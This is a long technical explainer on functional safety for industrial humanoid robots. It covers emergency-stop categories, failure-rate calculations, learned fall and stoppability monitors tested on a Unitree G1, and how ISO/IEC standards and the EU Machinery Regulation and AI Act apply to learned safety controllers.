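The red emergency button on a Universal Robots arm starts a Category 1 stop. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, typically starts a Category 2 stop when someone breaks a beam, and the arm can resume work later. A machine in a Category 2 stop still has power, so it can still move. The engineering article *Stop Categories* notes that IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, do not allow Category 2 for an emergency stop.

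An emergency button works only if someone notices the danger and reaches it in time. The ABB manual *Robot stopping functions* (ManualsLib) therefore treats the button as a complement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

### Failure rates from sensor to contactor

ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related machine controls, grades each safety function by performance level, from a to e. Certifico, a machinery safety site, gives a range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour for level a, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for level d, and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for level e. Levels d and e have the same ranges as SIL 2 and SIL 3, respectively.

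To calculate the level, an engineer divides the function into parts for detection, evaluation and reaction. In an ordinary machine, these parts are a sensor or button, a safety controller, and a pair of contactors (heavy switches that cut power to the motors). Each part's failure rate depends on whether it has a second channel, how long its components last, what share of dangerous failures its self-checks detect, and how well it resists common-cause failures. The engineer then adds the three rates.

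Contactors wear out with use, so their failure rate depends on how often they switch. Manufacturers state a figure called B10D, which Lundteigen defines in a university chapter on machinery safety as the number of cycles by which 10% of the components have failed dangerously. Suppose B10D is a million cycles and the machine stops ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. One contactor then fails dangerously at a rate of about

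0.1 × 3,650 / 1,000,000 = 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

or 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With two contactors in series, either one can cut the power, and the controller checks after each stop that both have opened. Almost the only remaining danger is a shared cause. If β is 10%, the pair's rate is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### A certified chain around a Unitree G1

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Siemens apply this method to a humanoid to find out where the method stops working. The robot, a Unitree G1, carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the workspace's edge, and a light curtain guards the open side.

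If someone breaks a light beam or presses the emergency button, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop message over a wireless network using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and runs a watchdog timer. The receiver can therefore detect lost, late or corrupted messages, so the radio link does not have to be reliable. If valid messages stop arriving, the robot has to halt by itself. A person must acknowledge every stop before work resumes.

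The cell has no contactors. A program on the robot's computer receives the message and commands Unitree's balancing policy to stop the robot and keep it upright. For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, calculated under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard that uses SILs. The table gives dangerous failures per hour.

| Part of the chain | Reference, ISO 13849-1 | Reference, IEC 62061 | Counterpart in the humanoid cell |
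|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency button |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, robot's computer and balancing policy |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | No figure |

The reference design would fail dangerously about once in 9,000 to 16,000 years, well within level e. Its two figures for the same contactors differ fivefold, so they depend heavily on each standard's assumptions. They also do not apply to the humanoid cell, because detection there relies mainly on a light curtain, while the reference design has only a button. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated failure rates for their own sensors and controller, but established methods exist for doing so.

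No such method covers the last part of the chain. The robot's computer is ordinary hardware without a safety rating, so even the receiving end of the wireless link has no certified failure rate. The balancing policy comes next, and nobody has established its failure rate or the share of faults that self-checks would detect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The standards are written for machines that become safe when they lose power, whereas a walking robot becomes dangerous. A conventional balance controller would leave the same gap because it would also have to keep running, but a proprietary policy is even harder to assess.

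### How far away the light curtain has to be

Stopping also takes time. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the safety controller and its input module take up to 50, the wireless link normally takes up to 39, and the robot's computer takes up to 20. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to reach a standstill. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. That total assumes the normal wireless delay, but the watchdog allows up to 192 milliseconds before it acts, which would make the worst case nearly 1.3 seconds.

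ISO 13855, a standard for the placement of protective devices, converts this time into a distance:

S = KT + C,

where K is a person's approach speed, set at 1.6 metres per second for walking, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before breaking a beam. With T at 1.12 seconds, KT is 1.8 metres, of which the robot's own reaction accounts for 1.6. With the full watchdog delay it is 2 metres, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which adds to the distance.

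Braking harder may not help, because too abrupt a halt can tip the robot over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down in a suitable place before it can stand still. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the point in the stride from which stopping takes longest. Even after the robot has stopped, a software fault or a strong push can bring it down, whereas a robot arm with its brakes on needs neither power nor computation to stay where it is.

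Ding and colleagues tested how the robot responds when communication fails by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. With so few trials, the true rate of falls could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Ding and colleagues leave needless stops and the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

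They explicitly decline to claim level e or SIL 3 for the whole system, and they do not present the curtain's distance as certified. They also do not settle the stop category, saying only that the halt tentatively resembles Category 1. But Category 1 ends with the power off, so a robot that keeps standing under power is closer to Category 2, which would be acceptable for the light curtain but not for the emergency button.

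Testing alone could hardly establish the missing failure rate. If the robot stops once an hour, demonstrating even the highest failure rate that level d allows would take about three million stops without a fall.

### The value of a state

A stop can succeed only from a state in which the robot is still able to regain its balance. Control theory measures this with a value function. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to a wall, with negative values for failure. The value of a state is the worst margin that will ever occur if the controller does the best it can from then on:

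V(x) = max over commands of [min over time of h(xₜ)].

If V is zero or more, the state is in the recoverable set. The cart in the first example had a margin of 1.5 metres, its distance from the wall, but needed 2 metres to stop, so its value was −0.5.

The function can be calculated one step at a time, since the worst future margin is either the present one or the worst that follows the best next command:

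V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))},

where f(x, u) is the state that command u leads to. If disturbances matter, the calculation also assumes the worst one at each step. The grid method described earlier repeats this for every point until the values stop changing.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the G1's posture and motion with 69 variables. A grid with only two values for each would have about 6 × 10²⁰ points. Ground contact adds another difficulty, because a foot about to slip and one about to hold can be in nearly identical states. Assuming the worst disturbance at every step would leave a uselessly small recoverable set, because several such disturbances together could overpower the robot from almost any state.

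### Learning when a fall is coming

Feng and colleagues, who work at Stanford University and Amazon, therefore trained a network to answer an easier question: if a particular balancing policy took over now, would the robot be standing still within three seconds? Let g(x) be a score that is zero or less when the robot is upright and nearly motionless, and higher the further it is from that condition. The network estimates

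V(x) = E[min over the next 150 steps of g(xₖ)],

the average, over random variations in friction, mass and sensor noise, of how close the robot gets to standing still. Low values are now the good ones. The function also no longer assumes the best available control. A state with a high value is one that this balancing policy would probably not recover from, although a better policy might.

Training uses two kinds of simulation. The first runs the balancing policy briefly and uses the network's own estimate for the rest, which takes less compute. The second runs the policy for the full three seconds 32 times from the same state and averages the results, which keeps the network's errors from compounding. A network trained without the full runs raised alarms during normal walking.

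The network also needs examples of a robot that is close to falling. To produce them, Feng and colleagues trained a second policy, the explorer, to disturb the simulated robot's hips and push its torso until the robot reached unfamiliar states not already known to be hopeless. The balancing policy then took over, and the outcome became new training data. This cycle ran 30 times in about six hours. Placing the robot directly in random poses does not work, because its feet may end up inside the floor, which makes the simulated physics go wrong.

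Some states remain unfamiliar however long the explorer runs, because it can push the robot only in certain ways. To detect these states, another network learns to copy the first network's estimates, with a fixed random component that makes the two sets of estimates diverge on states unlike the training data. The monitor treats a large difference as a sign that the robot may not recover.

### Error rates and falls prevented

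Feng and colleagues tested the network on states that followed a one-second, 100-newton push. Of the states it classed as recoverable, 5.6% were not. It wrongly classed 10.7% of the recoverable states as unrecoverable. In the hardest group of pushes, exploration raised the share of recoverable states that the network correctly classified from 43% to 87%.

They then let the monitor interrupt a simulated walking robot and hand control to the balancing policy. Each row of the table covers 4,096 runs per policy, and each run includes one push of random length. The "degraded" walking policy ran with noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

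| Longest push | Normal policy: falls without / with monitor | Runs interrupted | Degraded policy: falls without / with monitor | Runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% | 35.0% / 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% / 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% / 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% / 4.6% | 13.0% | 43.6% / 16.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% / 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% / 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal policy, the monitor warned of every fall, but under the strongest pushes it prevented only about a quarter of them. In the other cases, the balancing policy could no longer save the robot by the time the warning came. Under these pushes, the monitor interrupted 20.2% of runs, but the robot would have fallen in only 12.2% without it, so at least 39% of the interruptions were unnecessary. An unnecessary interruption does little harm if the robot only pauses. The monitor helped the degraded policy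 far more, but it interrupted nearly every run. It would therefore protect an experimental robot but not make it useful.

Under the strongest pushes, a confident prediction of a fall came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be long enough for the robot to begin a less harmful fall, as the G1 described earlier did when it used a learned fall to land away from a protected region. A bystander who reacted instantly and walked at 1.6 metres per second would cover 93 centimetres in that time.

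For the real G1, Feng and colleagues report demonstrations but no error rates. On the real robot, another network estimates the torso's height and velocity, so errors in those estimates would make the monitor less accurate. None of the 69 variables describes the floor, and a value averaged over many kinds of floor may understate the risk on a slippery one. Feng and colleagues also state that they have not calibrated the predicted probabilities of falling, so the robot may not fall in 10% of the cases where the predicted chance is 10%.

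### When stopping causes a collision

A robot that keeps its balance during a stop can still do damage. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 take an object from a conveyor cart and carry it elsewhere. Their stopping policy returns the robot to a standard upright pose without regard to its surroundings. If the policy takes over while the robot is reaching across the cart, an arm may hit something on the way back. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low while it walked.

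Sun and colleagues recorded states from the task, restarted a simulation from each one and ran the stopping policy to see whether the robot hit anything or fell. They then trained a network to predict the result. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states in which a stop would be unsafe and 70.0% of those in which it would be safe. Simulation also determined which of these states were safe, so the figures don't include errors in the simulated stop. Floor friction is one possible source of such errors. When Sun and colleagues raised it in simulation beyond the range used in training, the share of unsafe states the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

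At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues are wrong to argue that a reliability above 99% satisfies SIL 2. A miss rate of 0.6% falls in the SIL 2 band for protection that a plant needs at most once a year, but this robot enters unsafe states every time it handles an object. If the monitor had to catch one unsafe state an hour, it would miss one about every 160 hours, whereas SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The standard also requires controls on design errors, which test accuracy cannot replace. Ding and two of the other Siemens engineers, who co-authored Sun's paper, later took the sounder position of refusing to claim an integrity level.

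### Kneeling, walls and a second balance controller

One remedy is to bring the robot down under control before cutting the power, so that the cut does little harm. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first connected its humanoid, Digit, to an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication was lost. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a controlled (Category 1) stop. According to The Robot Report, the controller's functions meet level d. The robot's legs and balancing software still have to work until it has stopped.

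Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, stops or sits down when a person comes close (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when someone appears round a corner. Each descent interrupts the work, and the robot may block an aisle until it gets up. An expert quoted in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* objects more broadly to robots that stop whenever people approach, because the main use of a humanoid is to touch things, which is hard if its safety depends on never touching anything.

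Keeping people out with a barrier is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on the robot's balance, provided the barrier can stop a falling robot. All of Agility's earlier robots in the field worked behind barriers, but barriers take up space. Claims Journal quotes Agility's Daniel Diez saying that a warehouse cannot put 150 robots behind separate "10-by-20" walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. A light curtain needs less construction, but it only detects a person, so the robot still has to stop.

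A more ambitious remedy is a separate, certified balance controller that takes over when the main policy fails. Ding and colleagues plan to start with a safety-rated computer on the robot. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes one, the IGX Thor, which has built-in safety mechanisms, and refers buyers to its certification documents for what those mechanisms cover. Agility uses the IGX Thor in Digit 5 to detect people. A certified computer would come with a failure rate for its hardware, but that rate would not cover a policy that puts a foot in the wrong place, which is a systematic fault.

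Certifying the balance itself would probably require a simple controller, like the backup in the Simplex design, and the robot would then have to walk more slowly or switch to the backup sooner. Both controllers would share the same legs and battery, so if a knee motor failed in mid-step, the robot could fall whichever controller was running.

### What the standards leave out

ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, covers the robots and their installation. It does not cover the risks of mobility, according to the proposal for a new standard published as BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*. Ding and colleagues add that ISO 10218's methods for letting people work near robots assume that a robot is safe once it stops or loses power. These methods can be used to determine when a humanoid should stop, but not whether it will stay standing afterwards.

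Related standards do not fill this gap. According to the proposal, ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots, because they are to have their own standard.

That standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which ISO had sent to committee members for comment. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, also lists a planned European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

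The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not cover humanoids in shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate Part 2 will set requirements for installing a robot in a particular workplace, which would include much of what Ding and colleagues built. China may set its own rules sooner. Xinhua reported on 2 December 2026 that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for their electrical and mechanical safety.

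According to Novanta, ISO 25785-1 aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. If the final text's definition of a safe stop limits dangerous failures per hour for a robot that remains standing, manufacturers will need the failure rate missing from Ding's chain. If the definition accepts a posture that stays safe without power, ordinary contactors could keep the power off once the robot is kneeling, but the balance controller would still have to get the robot into that position.

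## Standards and law on learned controllers in machinery

Ding and colleagues declined to claim an integrity level for their humanoid's emergency stop, partly because a learned policy had to carry it out. A policy that only moves boxes faces few special rules, but one that people rely on to prevent an injury is part of a safety function and has to meet requirements written for conventional equipment. Standards bodies and the European Union (EU) are now working out how those requirements apply to trained networks.

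### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. Its software volume grades design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The only entry for AI concerns fault correction, in which a program forecasts faults and chooses a response while the system is running. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer who wants to use it at those levels has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

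The entry covers only one technique and leaves room for exceptions, so it is not a ban on AI above SIL 1. The larger obstacle is that, under the standard, engineers specify what the software must do and then test it against that specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, describes learned functions as driven less by specifications and more by data. For example, engineers use a network to estimate the states from which a humanoid can regain its balance because nobody can write them all down.

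ISO/IEC add that established safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. IEC's draft third edition is meant to clarify this.

### Levels of use and classes of technology

TR 5469 contains advice, not requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469's example classification scheme starts with the AI's job. The table adds some illustrations.

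| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that stops a robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network that checks the health of a sensor |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A program that drafts the logic of a trip |
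| B2 | Helps only with development, and no automatic decision results | A program that suggests test cases |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often a plant needs its trips |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour | Software confined to its own partition of a computer |

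A network frozen after training stays at level A rather than moving to level B, because it still runs inside the safety system.

The scheme then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II technology, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary. They cannot identify such methods for Class III technology. One component may contain technology from several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

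The level and class together lead to a recommendation:

- At level D, existing standards are sufficient whatever the class.
- At levels A1 to C, existing standards are sufficient for Class I, and Class II needs additional requirements as well.
- At levels A1 to C, no suitable set of requirements was known for Class III when ISO and IEC published the scheme in January 2024.

The AI may keep learning in operation only at level D. At the other levels, all learning must happen during development, because a function that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A cooling controller that learns for several hours on live servers, as Phaidra's did, could therefore be used only where it has no effect on a safety function.

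Most of the difficult cases depend on the boundary between Class II and Class III, but its definition contains no numerical test, so two assessors could reasonably put the same network in different classes. The additional methods in TR 5469 include switching to another controller when a detector finds a problem (as in the Simplex architecture), supervising the AI so that it stays within safe limits (as safety filters do), and using redundant or diverse networks (as in ensembles). Safety filters are more convincing than ensembles because a filter can come with a proof, while the networks in an ensemble can share an error.

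### The scheme applied to three learned components

A learned process controller backed by independent trips, like the one at Yokkaichi, belongs at level D only if the trips provide enough protection however often it triggers them. The scheme's example for level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and a learned controller may do that.

The storage tank's ordinary controller would cause an overflow once in ten years, and the owner accepts one in 10,000 years. With a yearly test, the shutdown function may have up to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour. If the designer assumes nothing about a new learned controller, every such failure could lead immediately to an overflow, so the limit falls by a factor of 20, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It is easier to stay at level C, restrict the policy's outputs and count how often it triggers alarms and trips.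 The policy then has to qualify as Class II, but this takes only modest evidence because the trips still provide most of the risk reduction.

A learned fall monitor that triggers a protective action is at level A1 if people's safety depends on it. The monitor of Feng and colleagues would not qualify on its present results, because it reduced falls by a factor of 3.3 at best, and even SIL 1 requires at least a factor of ten for protection that a machine seldom needs. A better detector alone would not close this gap, since much of it comes from the balancing policy that takes over after the warning. The monitor could still be used at level C as an extra measure behind a fence, where its failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

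The policy that has to carry out a humanoid's stop is also at level A1. Because its failure rate is unknown, any class other than III is hard to justify, and the scheme has no recommendation for class III. Changing the rest of the system would help more than training the policy further. If a fence can hold a falling robot, the fence provides the protection and the policy moves to level D. If a simple, certified balance controller carries out the stop, the learned policy moves to level C, because it still influences how often the backup has to act and how awkward the robot's posture is when it does.

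### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, subtitled "Requirements", entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The committee ballot on the worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, but the committee can still change the draft before publication.

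A specification sets requirements that a manufacturer can claim to meet and an assessor can check, which TR 5469 does not. According to BSI, the specification will cover the same subjects as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. It will also consider how security threats can affect safety. Its scope therefore allows for learned safety functions, but the scope alone does not determine how much evidence Part 1 will require for a network that is now in Class III.

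### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers may choose whether to follow these documents, but they must obey the law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines sold or first used in the EU, from chainsaws to warehouse robots, but exempts machines for military use and research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

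Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which a third party has to carry out the assessment. This third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. Two of the six categories concern machine learning:

- safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
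- machinery with built-in systems of this kind, although only those systems need the outside assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) gives its reasons in the recitals. Such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which might make harm more likely and more severe. A machine builder does not need a new certificate just for building in a component that a third party has already assessed.

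A learned process controller backed by independent trips performs no safety function, so neither category covers it. General requirements still apply, including that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal safety envelope. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

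Some of the general rules are awkward for a humanoid. After a normal stop, the machine has to cut the power to the motors concerned. An operational stop may leave the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition, which a balancing robot could try to do. But a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a robot that falls when it loses power can hardly meet this rule without a fence or a mechanism that holds it up. The European Union accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, but the manufacturer then has to come as close as possible.

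The original risk assessment should cover any retraining the manufacturer planned. If a warehouse owner retrains a robot's gait in a way the manufacturer did not plan for, and the robot becomes less stable and needs new measures to keep it from falling over, the retraining legally counts as a substantial modification. The owner then takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the robot again.

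### Whether a frozen policy is self-evolving

Most learned controllers stop learning before delivery, and the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers any system that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, including a reinforcement learning policy frozen after training. On this view, the danger comes from behaviour that nobody programmed explicitly, and that danger remains after the network is frozen. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from a broad reading. But the argument fits the EU's stated reasons, since a frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one still learning.

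The wording gives more support to a narrow reading. The European Union exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" in recital 55, and a frozen network cannot learn. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. However, recital 55 also describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which fits a conventional trip better than a trained network.

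The practical effect depends on the component. The table applies to a network frozen after training, in a machine that needs no outside assessment for any other reason.

| Component | Who assesses it if "self-evolving" includes frozen networks | Who assesses it if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system, sold separately, that detects people | Notified body | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover it |
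| Camera system or fall monitor that a robot maker builds in | Notified body | Manufacturer |
| Balance policy that carries out a protective stop | Notified body | Manufacturer |
| Process controller behind independent trips | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

The first row hardly depends on the dispute because the regulation has a separate category for devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices without a third party only if harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for this purpose, cover all the relevant requirements. The dispute matters most for systems that a robot maker builds into its own robots. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of a humanoid could approve its own learned stop, although this is the component for which TR 5469 has no recommendation.

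The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status report from a compliance software company, says that on 5 November 2026 an expert group approved the first four chapters, which cover topics such as cybersecurity and vibration. In October the guide's editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer that relies on a frozen network for safety would be prudent to plan for an outside assessment.

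### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery, so a manufacturer could have had to satisfy two laws for the same safety component. The EU changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

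The Omnibus moves machinery to the part of the AI Act for products that mainly follow their own sector's rules. The test for whether a system is high-risk still applies, but most of the obligations will come through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation, including ones on quality management, record keeping and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

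For about 18 months from January 2027, notified bodies will assess learned safety components under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, before the additional requirements for AI have to apply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under that regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards recognised under the AI Act. EUROGIP says that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

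The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects classification under the AI Act, which treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product has to undergo a third-party assessment. If frozen networks do not count as self-evolving, many learned safety functions in machinery will be subject to neither that assessment nor the new requirements. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because of this exception, a robot's gait policy could be classed as high-risk even if it has no protective purpose, but only if the robot needs a third-party assessment.

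### Whether learning belongs in safety functions

Engineers who would keep learning out of safety functions can argue that training networks creates problems that a fence or a pressure switch avoids. ISO/IEC warn that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, which are when a safety function has to act. Testing cannot easily make up for this, because it would require too many hours without a failure. A learned monitor may also share a simulator with the policy it supervises, so both can misjudge the same conditions, such as a slippery floor.

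Other engineers answer that some hazards have no adequate conventional detector. A light curtain cannot distinguish a person from a pallet or detect someone already inside the guarded area. No single sensor measures whether a humanoid is about to fall, because that depends on its whole posture and motion. An imperfect detector may still prevent injuries where there would otherwise be none. ISO and IEC see potential for AI in safety functions to reduce risk in new ways, and EUROGIP cites vision systems that detect humans as an example of AI that affects safety.

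This argument is stronger for falls than for people. Conventional devices can protect people from many machines, but they take up floor space and cause needless stops, so the reason to use a learned detector there is often productivity. For falls, the obvious conventional alternative is a simple limit on tilt. Feng and colleagues' results do not show how much better their monitor is than such a limit, and a comparison would be fairly easy to run in simulation.

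Where a conventional detector exists, the two sides can agree to use it alongside a learned one. Suppose a safety-rated laser scanner fails to stop a mobile robot on one approach in 1,000, and a learned camera system would catch nine in ten of the people the scanner misses. If either device can stop the robot and neither can cancel the other's stop, the robot fails to stop on one approach in 10,000. The manufacturer claims only the scanner's figure, so the camera stays at level C. This works for a wheeled robot that can stop harmlessly, but needless stops could make a humanoid fall.

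The camera's level also depends on how the owner uses the robot. If the camera seems reliable and the owner lets the robot drive too fast for the scanner to stop it in time, people's safety depends on the network. The camera is then at level A1, even though nobody has changed its software.
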